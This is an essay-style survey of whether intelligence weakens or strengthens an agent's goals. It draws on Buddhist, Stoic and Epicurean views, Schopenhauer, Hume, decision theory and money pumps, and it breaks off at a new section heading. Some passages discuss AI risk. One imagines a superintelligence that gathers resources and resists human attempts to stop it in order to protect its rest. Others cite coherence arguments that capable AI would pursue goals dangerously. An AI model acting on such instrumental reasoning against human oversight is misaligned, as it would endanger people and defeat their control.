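# Does Greater Intelligence Weaken or Strengthen Goal-Directedness?

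## What it means for intelligence to weaken or strengthen goals

Philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers disagree about what happens to the goals of an agent (a person, animal or machine) as it becomes more intelligent. One view is that understanding weakens desire, and that the wisest people want least. The other is that ability makes an agent more purposeful, in that it pursues its goals more consistently and discovers more things it needs to achieve them. For most of its history, the question was about people. Engineers now build increasingly capable artificial agents, so the answer also bears on what those machines will do.

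Two men of the fourth century BC can stand for the two views. Diogenes the Cynic lived in a tub in Athens and threw away his cup when he saw a child drinking from his hands, according to his ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition). When Alexander the Great offered him any favour he liked, Diogenes asked him to stand out of the light. In Plutarch's version, in *Plutarch's Lives* (1919 translation), Alexander admired him for it. Alexander himself behaved very differently at Tyre, an island city he attacked in 332 BC from a causeway that his men were building out from the shore. In *The Anabasis of Alexander*, Arrian's history of the campaign, the defenders burn his siege towers and engines, so Alexander starts a wider causeway, orders new engines and leaves for Sidon to collect warships. The siege lasted seven months, according to Scientific American's *How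 Alexander the Great Laid Waste to an Island Fortress*. Both men are generally considered intelligent, which is part of the difficulty in deciding between the two views.

### Terms

Intelligence, or capability, is how well an agent can achieve a wide range of goals or solve a wide range of problems, regardless of which goals it has. A navigator who can bring a ship to any port the owner names is more capable than one who knows only the way home. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word in nearly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes it from a richer notion of rationality that also evaluates ends, using Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan extremely well.

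The old claim that the wise want few things is true by definition if wisdom includes wanting the right things and few things are worth wanting. It could turn out to be false if "wise" only means intelligent, in the narrower sense that doesn't depend on what a person wants.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent organises its behaviour around achieving particular outcomes. A mouse in a maze is highly goal-directed if it turns towards the cheese at every fork, and not at all goal-directed if it turns at random.

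A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Alexander, for example, wanted ships in order to take Tyre. Comfort is more like a final goal, since people usually stop asking "Why?" once someone names a desire that basic, as Daniel Dennett (1981) remarks in *True Believers*. A rough test for telling the two apart is that an instrumental goal should lapse once it stops being useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put an AI language model in a grid of squares and told it to reach a goal square. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were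 towards the key. The model may have come to treat keys as worth having, or the key may merely have distracted it, and its moves alone don't show which.

An agent prefers one option to another if it ranks that option higher, as someone does who chooses tea when coffee is also available. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, someone with transitive preferences who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A student who cannot rank law against music, and still cannot when the law school adds a small scholarship, has incomplete preferences. If she had been indifferent, the scholarship would have made her prefer law. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers outcomes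 with higher numbers, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water.

When the number of options is finite, an agent's preferences have a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. If they are, each option's score can be the number of options, including itself, that the agent doesn't prefer to it. Suppose the agent prefers tea to coffee. By transitivity, every option that counts toward coffee's score also counts toward tea's. Tea counts toward its own score but not coffee's, so tea scores higher. Conversely, cyclic preferences (tea over coffee, coffee over water, water over tea) have no utility function, because tea's score would have to be higher than itself. Preferences that leave a pair unranked have none either, because any two numbers can be ranked.

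Coherence means that an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. The usual argument for it is the money pump, in which an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it worse off than when it began. But coherence doesn't measure how much an agent wants. Someone who wants only to lie in the sun can be as coherent as someone who wants to conquer the world, and doubling every utility an agent assigns leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged.

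### Four ways of wanting less

"Wanting less" can mean having fewer wants, pursuing them less hard, holding them less consistently or dropping them sooner. Diogenes shows why these should be kept separate, since he had few wants but pursued them persistently. When the philosopher Antisthenes, who took no pupils, drove him away, Diogenes persisted until Antisthenes gave in. According to *Vitae philosophorum*, he offered his head when Antisthenes raised a staff against him. When people told him to rest in his old age, he asked whether a runner should slow down near the finish.

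A hypothetical example separates all four. Ines keeps an orchard, and between the ages of thirty and fifty she learns so much about growing things that she can get almost any result she aims for.

| | Ines at thirty | Ines at fifty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wants | Twelve, among them prizes, rare trees and the neighbours' praise | Two: a new variety of pear, and shade to read in | Fewer |
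| Strength of pursuit | An hour a week on each | Most of the daylight on the pear | Stronger |
| Consistency of preferences | Would swap a plum tree for a pear, the pear for a quince, and the quince for a plum | Ranks all her trees without a cycle | More consistent |
| Persistence over time | Has had the same twelve wants since childhood | Takes up a new pair of wants every second year | Shorter |

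Skill has weakened her goals as measured by number and persistence but strengthened them as measured by strength and consistency, and an average of the four measures would be meaningless.

The number of wants is the hardest to determine, because it depends on how finely the observer describes the goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse in the maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. An agent that talks may also seem to want more than a silent one simply because it can be specific. As Dennett points out, one could hardly ascribe a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled Burgundy to a creature that could not order them. The numbers of final and instrumental goals can also move in opposite directions. Alexander had one city to take, and to take it he came to want a wider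 causeway, new siege engines and a fleet.

Strength is easier to measure. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that psychologists use on people. In progress ratio tasks, the subject must do more and more work for another reward of the same size. In the anagram persistence test, the subject tries to make words out of given letters, and sometimes no word exists. Both tests measure how long people keep trying. This doesn't separate strength from persistence, because someone who stops after five minutes may have cared little from the start or may have cared a good deal and then lost interest. It also matters which goal the agent drops, because an engineer who abandons a failing design for a bridge still wants to build the bridge.

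An agent can behave inconsistently and still want things strongly. A man who buys cigarettes every evening and throws them away every morning wants two incompatible things and works for both. He wants no less than a man who never thinks about smoking, but an observer who looked only at the net result would wrongly conclude that he pursues his goals weakly. Erratic behaviour in a person or an AI model is therefore evidence of inconsistency, and showing that the agent wants anything less strongly takes further evidence. Dennett holds that when people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly which desires they have.

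### Three claims about the link

If one of the four does change as intelligence rises, someone who reports the change might be claiming any of three things.

The causal claim is that intelligence itself weakens or strengthens an agent's goals. Because the agent understands more, it gives up a want, makes its preferences more consistent or adopts a new intermediate goal. Both the sage's admirers and the decision theorists usually mean something like this.

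The weaker, correlational claim is that intelligence and some pattern of wanting go together in the minds we know. For example, a good education might make people both cleverer and more patient without the cleverness causing the patience. It is doubtful how far such a pattern would extend to other minds. Bostrom pictures human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours.

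The training claim is that training for ability also produces goal-directedness. Developers who reward a model for finishing long tasks may make it both more skilled and more persistent. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could measure goal-directedness during training, either to increase it for more autonomous agents or to monitor it for safety. Their proposal isn't evidence that training has had this effect, but it shows how goal-directedness could rise alongside ability without ability being the cause.

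The claims have different implications when ability grows by some other route. For example, a model might improve only by learning to predict chemistry texts, with no tasks to finish. If the causal claim is right, the model's goals should still shift. If the training claim is the full explanation, they should stay roughly the same. The correlational claim alone doesn't imply either result.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It concerns which agents are possible, so it is compatible with a strong tendency for capable agents to want less, or to want more.

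### Reading goals from behaviour

All of these claims require an observer to say what an agent wants, which can't be observed directly. Dennett's answer is the intentional stance, which *Intentional Systems* (1971) develops using the example of a chess computer. One could predict the computer's next move from its circuitry (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but both are hopelessly laborious. Its opponent does better to ask which move would be best given the rules and the aim of winning. Taking the intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to desire, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Anything that observers can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).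 Observers can therefore ascribe a goal to a person, a clam or a computer without first settling what, if anything, it feels.

The obvious objection is that this attributes goals to too many things. A lectern behaves exactly as if it desired above all to stay where it is. Dennett replies that the stance adds nothing there, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. Thermostats are a harder case, and Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the requirement that a goal unify behaviour that a lower-level description would leave unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and a physiological description would be unlikely to reveal what those episodes have in common. A simple thermostat has one switch and one mechanism, so its wiring diagram already shows what its actions have in common. This suggests a workable behaviourist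 sense of wanting, in which a system wants an outcome if it reliably brings it about from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever goes on inside, a standard that Alexander at Tyre easily meets.

The stance has a built-in bias, though, when used to study how intelligence affects goals. The observer first assumes that the agent is rational, then revises downward when its performance reveals flaws. A skilled agent will therefore fit the stance better than a clumsy one with exactly the same wants, and its goals will look stronger because it fails less. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure in an AI model may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. Everitt and colleagues try to correct for this bias by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities in full.

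Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any correction will be enough. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so nobody can tell a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering at random. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett, however, insists that the success or failure of the intentional stance is a perfectly objective fact. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the observer chooses the model, but how well it fits the behaviour is a matter of fact. Comparing a weaker agent with a stronger one therefore means something only if the observer describes the goal in the same way for both.

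It is even harder to attribute goals to language models. With an animal, an observer can reasonably start by guessing that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and work back from there to what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that there is no such list for language models, so both their goals and their beliefs are often unknown, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

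### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical accounts of desire can establish what would have to be true for insight to remove a desire, and which kinds of mind are conceivable, but not how often insight has this effect or how common those minds are. Formal arguments apply more widely, since a theorem about complete and transitive preferences holds for every agent that has them, including agents nobody has built. Whether a real agent has such preferences, or would acquire them as it grew more capable, is an empirical question.

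Observers can identify goals most reliably in people and animals, and they can measure ability and effort separately in the same individual. However, most comparisons between more and less intelligent people can show only whether intelligence correlates with goal-directedness, and all of them are limited to human minds, which Bostrom describes as a small cluster in the space of possible minds.

Experimenters can put an AI model through the same situation hundreds of times, change one feature, and examine the model's internal activity. Besides counting moves, Arghal and colleagues trained probes (small programs that read information out of that activity) and recovered a coarse map of the grid with the approximate position of the goal. But that goal came from the experimenters' instructions. Such a test can show how hard a model pursues an assigned goal, but hardly anything about how many goals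 it has of its own. Comparisons between older and newer models have a further weakness, because training usually changes along with ability. When both change, the causal claim and the training claim predict the same result.

Records of AI agents at work are the most natural evidence on persistence because they cover longer periods than experiments do and include obstacles that no experimenter planned. But they rarely include a control group, and an agent that abandons a project may have dropped the goal or only lost track of it. Design studies can prove that high capability does not require long-range goals if they produce a single highly capable system without them. That system would not show what goals capable systems develop when nobody designs out long-range ones.

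## Philosophical accounts: does understanding remove desire?

Buddhists, Epicureans, Stoics and the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer all believed that people want many things only because they misunderstand them. They disagreed about what people misunderstand and about how much a wise person would still want. Only Schopenhauer thought that complete understanding would end all desire.

### Four cases for wanting less

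By tradition, *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion* is the Buddha's first discourse after his awakening. In it he traces suffering to craving (*taṇhā* in Pali) and names three kinds: craving for sensual pleasure, craving to exist in some form, and craving not to exist. He teaches that suffering ends when craving fades completely, and that an eightfold path leads there. In another discourse, translated at Access to Insight, a disciple who sees that no feeling, perception or state of consciousness is "mine" or "my self" becomes disenchanted with all of them, then dispassionate, and finally free.

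In Buddhism, the ideal person still has aims. The Thai monk Phra Payutto, in *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of his treatise *Buddhadhamma*, distinguishes craving from *chanda*, or wholesome desire. He gives the example of two people sweeping a house. Sarah sweeps because she wants the house to be clean, and she enjoys both the work and the result. Harry sweeps because his mother has promised him sweets, so he does it badly and would skip it if he could get the sweets another way. Payutto concludes that craving more often leads people to avoid action than to act, and that people who replace it with wholesome desire do more. On this view, wisdom reduces the number of a person's wants but not how hard they pursue the rest.

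*Buddhadhamma* acknowledges, however, that the Pali canon uses *chanda* for both good and bad desires, and that the neat division between the two terms follows later commentaries. Webster's *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon* (2005) likewise finds *chanda* both in the first of the five hindrances to meditation, where it means desire for sense pleasures, and among the four bases of spiritual power. But the texts tell monks to rouse desire and make an effort to develop wholesome states of mind, so they still distinguish good desire from bad, even though their vocabulary varies.

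Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, calls some desires natural and others empty in his *Letter to Menoeceus*. Some natural desires are necessary for happiness, for the body's comfort or for life itself, and the rest are merely natural. A thirsty man's desire for water is necessary, a desire for expensive food is merely natural, and a desire for a statue in one's honour is empty. Someone who understands this can direct every choice towards a healthy body and a calm mind. Epicurus says in the letter that a creature free of pain and fear has no need to look for anything more. He valued knowledge for the same reason, and claims in *Extant Remains* that we would not need natural science if we were not troubled by the sky, by death and by our failure to grasp the limits of pains and desires.

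The Stoics thought the mistake lay in people's judgements about what is good. In *The Handbook*, Epictetus warns that anyone who desires what he cannot control risks disappointment. He advises beginners to suspend all desire for now and to pursue whatever they must with restraint. This advice rests on the Stoic theory that a passion such as greed or terror involves judging something to be good or bad. Since the Stoics held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, they considered most such judgements false. Their sage would still choose health over sickness when he could, and would still have what they called wish, a reasoned desire for what is truly good.

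Schopenhauer gives the most pessimistic account in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), where he argues that the inner nature of everything is will, a blind striving with no final goal. Wanting comes from lack and therefore hurts, and satisfaction soon gives way to a new want or to boredom. The more clearly a creature understands, the more it suffers, and the genius suffers most. The intellect normally serves the will by finding things to pursue. A few people, however, come to see that the separation between individuals is only an appearance, and that the same will strives and suffers in all of them. This knowledge quiets their will, and they turn to chastity, poverty and fasting. Schopenhauer did not regard suicide as a denial of the will, because he thought that people who kill themselves still want life and reject only the conditions in which they live.

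### The shared argument

All four make some version of the following argument:

1. A person desires something because of a belief about it, for example that it will bring lasting satisfaction.
2. Without the belief, the person would no longer have the desire.
3. The belief is false.
4. Anyone who understands enough will see that it is false.
5. So anyone who understands enough will lose the desire.

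The argument clearly works for some desires. A prospector who wants to dig up a hillside because he thinks it contains gold will stop wanting to when he learns that it doesn't. But he still wants gold, and if he learned this by studying geology, he may now want to dig up several other hillsides. To show that the wise want less overall, one would also have to show that most desires depend on false beliefs and that understanding removes desires faster than it creates them.

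It is also unclear whether intelligence, in the sense of skill at achieving goals, brings the kind of understanding that weakens desire. *Buddhadhamma* describes a "counterfeit wisdom" that merely finds pleasures for craving to pursue, such as a place of amusement a student could visit instead of going to school. A cleverer student would know of more such places. Schopenhauer similarly distinguishes the ordinary intellect from the rare insight that quiets the will, so his view gives little support to the claim that ability as such weakens desire.

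Desires for fame, for an end to pain and for another person's welfare respond differently to the argument.

Epicurus remarks in his *Principal Doctrines* that some people sought fame to be safe from others, and that if they didn't become safe, they did not get what they had naturally wanted. A politician with this motive should lose interest in fame once he notices how many enemies famous people have. But a poet might want people to read her after her death for its own sake, without expecting any safety or pleasure from it. She has made no mistake about the facts. A Stoic such as Epictetus, who lists reputation among the things beyond our power, would reply that she is wrong to think that fame is good. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can be mistaken about that in the way that the prospector was mistaken about the gold.

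A woman with toothache wants the pain to stop, and this desire doesn't seem to depend on any false belief. If she learns more about teeth, she will probably also want to see a dentist. Insight might remove a fear that the pain will never end, but for Epicurus and the Buddha, the desire to be free of suffering is the reason for seeking insight. The Stoics are the exception, because they denied that pain is truly bad, although even they preferred to avoid it.

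Concern for another's welfare might even grow with understanding. Payutto compares it to enjoying the sight of a flourishing tree and wishing it to be complete. Buddhists call this feeling towards other living creatures loving-kindness (*mettā*) and count it as wholesome desire. If the underlying error is belief in a lasting self, correcting it removes a reason to put one's own wants first and leaves the concern for others in place. Schopenhauer also thought that people become kinder when they recognise that their separateness is an illusion, at least until this insight quiets their will entirely. And a doctor who understands more about disease will notice more of what her patients need.

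The argument therefore removes only one of these three desires, the desire for fame, and is most convincing when fame is an instrumental goal.

### What it means to desire something

Whether insight can remove a desire also depends on what a desire is. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) identifies three main answers: that desire is essentially a matter of action, of pleasure or of reward-based learning. Other philosophers connect desire to goodness. Suppose Tomas wants a promotion, then learns that the colleagues who got one were no happier a year later. The four accounts make different predictions about what happens to his desire.

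The most widely held account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If Tomas wanted the promotion only as a means to happiness, he will now stop pursuing it, but if he wanted it for its own sake, the news won't affect him. As he understands office politics better, he will find more ways to act on the same desire, so on this account greater understanding can lead a person to do more in pursuit of an unchanged final goal. The philosopher Dennis Stampe objected that being disposed to do something isn't always wanting it. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault may end up serving that way, even though he doesn't want to fault.

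On the pleasure account, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. If Tomas is still delighted whenever he imagines his new title, he still wants the promotion despite what he has learned. Galen Strawson, who defends this account, thinks creatures with no disposition to act at all could still feel pleasure and displeasure, and that such creatures would have desires. If so, a hermit who sits still all day may be full of desire, and his stillness would be poor evidence that wisdom had removed it.

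The simplest account in terms of goodness is that to desire something is to believe that it is good. If Tomas concludes that the promotion would not be good, his desire ends by definition. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that to desire something is for it to appear good. This matters to the argument for wanting less, because things can keep appearing a certain way after we stop believing they are that way. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who understands optics, and the promotion might likewise go on looking good to Tomas after he has decided that it isn't.

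Timothy Schroeder defends the learning account, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. This is the unconscious process by which rewards strengthen whatever led to them. A baby whose mother's presence often precedes food and a dry bottom may come to want her presence for its own sake, without working out that she is useful. Likewise, an argument wouldn't necessarily remove a desire that many small rewards had built up. Schroeder identifies the mechanism with the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Studies of rats suggest that this system is distinct from pleasure, because rats deprived of it still seem to enjoy tastes. If he is right, Tomas could discover that promotions give him no pleasure and still want the next one.

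Only the simplest version of the goodness account guarantees that insight will remove a desire, and it also guarantees that a person who discovers a new good will gain one. On the other accounts, whether insight removes a desire depends on the person's psychology, so the question has to be studied through experiments, including those on meditation.

### Hume's reply

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone can never oppose a passion; only another passion can. Reason discovers facts, such as that a bridge has collapsed, but that fact changes someone's plans only if they want to cross the river. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his own finger.

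Hume allowed that a passion gives way immediately when the person sees that it rests on a false belief that something exists or that some means will work. He could therefore agree with Epicurus about the politician and explain why the prospector stopped digging. But he denied that understanding the facts can show a final goal to be mistaken. If he is right, any level of understanding could be combined with any final goal, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

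The philosopher Michael Smith defends a modern version based on direction of fit. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires function to make the world fit them. If a man believes that a shop is open and then sees that it is shut, he normally stops believing it. If he wants the shop to be open, he normally still wants this after seeing that it is shut, and he may knock on the door. No observation can show that a desire is false, so facts can remove one only by changing a belief on which it depends. Some philosophers reply that there are states with both directions of fit, sometimes called "besires", which represent something as good or required and also motivate the person to act.

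Smith only partly agrees with Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people who believe they would want something if they were rational tend to start wanting it for its own sake. For instance, someone who concludes that she would want to give money to poor countries if she were rational may come to want to give it. It is hard to tell whether this desire is a new final goal or only a way of satisfying an older desire to be rational. If Smith is right, reflection can add final goals as well as remove them.

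### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The American philosopher David Lewis used decision theory to argue against the idea that desires are beliefs about the good. His argument matters here because, if a desire were such a belief, correcting the belief would also correct the desire.

A simple case shows how the argument works. Ruth is wondering whether to go to a school meeting. Let A be the proposition that she goes and G the proposition that her going is good. Count her going as worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. P(G) is the probability she gives to G, and V(A) is how much she wants to go. If her desire is a belief about goodness, its strength should equal her confidence:

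V(A) = P(G)

Decision theory, however, says that the value of an option is the average value of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probability if it happens. In Ruth's case that average is the probability that going is good given that she goes:

V(A) = P(G | A)

Both equations can hold only if P(G) = P(G | A), and ordinary learning can break this equality. Suppose Ruth initially thinks there is a ½ chance that she will go and, independently, a ½ chance that going is good. The four possible cases then each have a probability of ¼. Both sides of the equality are ½, so there is no conflict yet.

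A well-informed friend now tells her that either she will go or going would be good. This rules out only the case where she stays home and going would have been bad. Going is good in two of the three remaining cases, so P(G) rises to ⅔. She goes in two of the three, and going is good in one of those two, so P(G | A) is still ½. Her belief that going is good is now stronger, but her desire, as decision theory calculates it, is no stronger than before. A desire can't be identical to a belief if rational learning can change one without changing the other.

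Several philosophers have replied by changing the equation. Huw Price (1989) proposed that a desire corresponds to the belief that something is good on the supposition that it happens, P(G | A). Ruth's desire and this conditional belief are both still ½ after she hears from her friend, so they remain equal. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek (1997) also defended a reformulated link between desire and belief within decision theory, while John Broome (1991) questioned whether the theory captures the right notions of desire and goodness. Stampe and Oddie can avoid the problem by pointing out that an appearance of goodness isn't a belief.

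Lewis's argument doesn't refute the case for wanting less. That case requires only that some desires depend on beliefs, as the prospector's does, not that every desire is a belief. And if Price's version is correct, someone who became convinced that fame would not be good if she had it would stop wanting fame.

### Wanting not to want

Anyone who sets out to give up desire seems to need a desire to do so. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, an early Buddhist discourse, the Buddha's disciple Ānanda explains that monks aim to abandon desire, and that part of the method is to develop concentration founded on desire. The brahman Uṇṇābha objects that such a path would never end, because nobody can use desire to abandon desire. In reply, Ānanda gets him to agree that he had wanted to come to the monastery that day and that this desire subsided when he arrived. Ānanda then says that a fully awakened person's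 desire for awakening subsides in the same way. Distinguishing craving from wholesome desire can't settle the matter on its own, because the Pali in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* uses the same word, *chanda*, for the desire that monks should abandon and for the desire that Uṇṇābha thinks they can't use to abandon it.

Three philosophers revived the dispute around 1980. In *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1979), Herman argued that the desire to be free of desire is itself a desire, and that trying to satisfy it only produces another, so those who try will always fail. He thought that once people realise there is nothing they can do, they let go, and that letting go is nirvana, the state they could not reach by trying.

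Alt, in *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1980), answered that the impossibility doesn't follow. Whales and elephants are kinds of mammal, but mammals could still die out. A person who begins by adding a desire isn't disobeying the instruction to give up desires, just as someone who bends his knees isn't disobeying an instruction to jump. If the desire to be rid of desire is ever satisfied, it disappears like any other satisfied desire, which is essentially Ānanda's answer.

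Visvader (1980), in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"*, accepted that the method can work but thought Alt had made it look too easy. He compared the student to someone who has to get rid of all his tools and buys a tool-carrier to take them away. That person can put the carrier down at the end, but the last desire is much harder to put down, because the student has come to rely on desiring to get things done. Herman (1980), in *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism*, replied that he had meant a practical difficulty, not a logical one. He compared it to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism, that people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it.

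Alt is right about the logic, but whether the last desire goes away is a question about human psychology. Schopenhauer was closer to Herman on this, since he thought that nobody could deny the will by intending to and that the denial comes suddenly, as if from outside. Webster thinks the debate rests on a misconception, because Buddhism never condemned every kind of desire. Visvader expects an enlightened person to still want to drink tea, go for a walk or help other people.

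A monk who spends forty years trying to reduce his desires is much like Diogenes until his last desire is gone. Both men have few wants and one demanding goal that they pursue persistently.

### A superintelligence at rest

The writer Alberto Romero applied the old idea to machines in an essay for his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. He argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) would seek rest. His graph shows humans as less satisfied than either their pets or a superintelligence, which he attributes mainly to their level of intelligence.

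One reader asked Romero to explain how intelligence would neutralise its own goals. In the traditional argument, insight removes desire by correcting a false belief, so it would work on an AI only if the AI's goals depended on false beliefs. Another reader pointed out that inner peace seems to require feelings, and Romero accepted that his premise might be wrong. Epicurus recommended peace to creatures that suffer from pain and fear, and a machine that felt neither would gain nothing from it. A third reader doubted that an AI would have a survival instinct, since evolution gave animals both instinct and intelligence and the two are separable. That would make a quiet superintelligence more plausible, but insight would not be the cause, because the machine would never have had the desires that insight is supposed to remove.

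The most serious objection is that even an agent that wants only rest has a reason to protect it. A reader asked how such a superintelligence would regard "a planet of noisy, nosy humans capable of disturbing that rest", or a universe with forces that can smash a planet. Romero replied that he would go far away and never come back. But a superintelligence would need a spacecraft, energy and a safe destination to do that, and humans might try to stop it from acquiring them. Its one final goal would therefore give it many instrumental ones. The Buddha counted even the craving not to exist as craving, and an agent that clings to its rest hasn't stopped wanting either. An agent that didn't mind being disturbed would have no reason to protect its rest or to leave.

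## Formal arguments from consistent choice

Buddhists and Stoics argued about where desires come from, but decision theorists ask only whether an agent's preferences are consistent. Their reasoning mostly favours the view that intelligence strengthens goal-directedness. An agent whose preferences conflict can lose things it values and get nothing in return, so a more capable agent should remove the conflicts and pursue outcomes more systematically.

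### The utility theorem

Scores such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water record only a ranking. We can't use them to work out whether someone would give up a guaranteed coffee for a coin toss between tea and water. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published conditions under which numbers can also represent someone's preferences between options like these, which involve chance.

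They considered lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out their four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries, and transitivity covers indifference as well as preference. The other two are new:

- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
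- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a lottery between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when someone could assign a utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

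EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose a woman likes tea best and water least, and let tea have a utility of 1 and water 0. The axioms guarantee that some chance of tea (otherwise water) is exactly as good to her as a guaranteed coffee. If that chance is 70%, coffee has a utility of 0.7. Now suppose she must choose between a coin toss for coffee or water and a 40% chance of tea (otherwise water). The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the other lottery 0.4, so she takes the 40% chance of tea. The independence axiom justifies this calculation because it lets her replace the coffee in the coin toss with the 70% chance of tea that she likes equally well, which makes the coin toss equivalent to a 35% chance of tea.

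The woman needn't do any arithmetic. The theorem says only that her choices will look as if she had.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should obey the axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) tries to supply the reason, and begins with an academic choosing between three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a $500 cut in pay. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. The dean gives her A, then charges her $20 for each swap to a contract she prefers. She swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, which leaves her with the contract she started with and $60 less.

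The same thing happens if she starts with 10 units of money and pays 1 unit per swap:

| Swap | Why she accepts | Contract she then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | 10 |
| A for C | She prefers C to A | C | 9 |
| C for B | She prefers B to C | B | 8 |
| B for A | She prefers A to B | A | 7 |

She is 3 units poorer, and if the dean offers her C again she will pay for it.

The pump works only if she will pay at least a little for something she prefers and considers each swap as if it were the last. If she knew all three offers in advance, she could reason backwards and see that once she held B, she would pay to return to A. Accepting B would therefore leave her with A and 7 units. She would rather keep C and 9 units, so she would make the first swap and stop there. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this pump but argues that other versions work against agents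 who look ahead.

Violating the independence axiom can also lose a person money. A man might prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so independence requires him to rank both pairs the same way. Suppose he holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where it pays $3,000. He pays a dollar to swap it for a ticket that has an 80% chance of paying $4,000 if it reaches the second round. If it does, he faces the first pair of options and pays another dollar to swap back to the $3,000. Whatever happens, he ends up a dollar or two worse off than if he had kept his original ticket.

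Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and just as much to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. Paying may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

### From money pumps to capable agents

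Writers on AI safety turned these arguments into a prediction, which Thornley traces to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it is liable to lose something it values for nothing.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Many of these writers went on to conclude that such systems would be goal-directed and therefore dangerous if their goals differed from ours.

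The losses described in a coherence argument can change an agent's preferences only if something responds to them. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three ways this could happen. The agent might notice its losses and reform itself, its makers might correct it (or select more successful versions), or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. The causal claim requires the agent's own intelligence to produce the change, which happens only in the first case. If developers correct a system to avoid losses from its mistakes, that supports the training claim. Competition could produce a correlation between ability and coherence among the survivors even if no individual agent changed.

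Self-reform is also quite demanding. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists roughly four requirements: the agent must detect the conflict among its preferences, face a realistic enough risk of loss to make resolving the conflict a priority, be able to alter its preferences, and regard the loss as a reason to change. A sufficiently confused agent might instead infer that losing money is good, since it lost the money through trades that each seemed good.

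### Does coherence imply goals?

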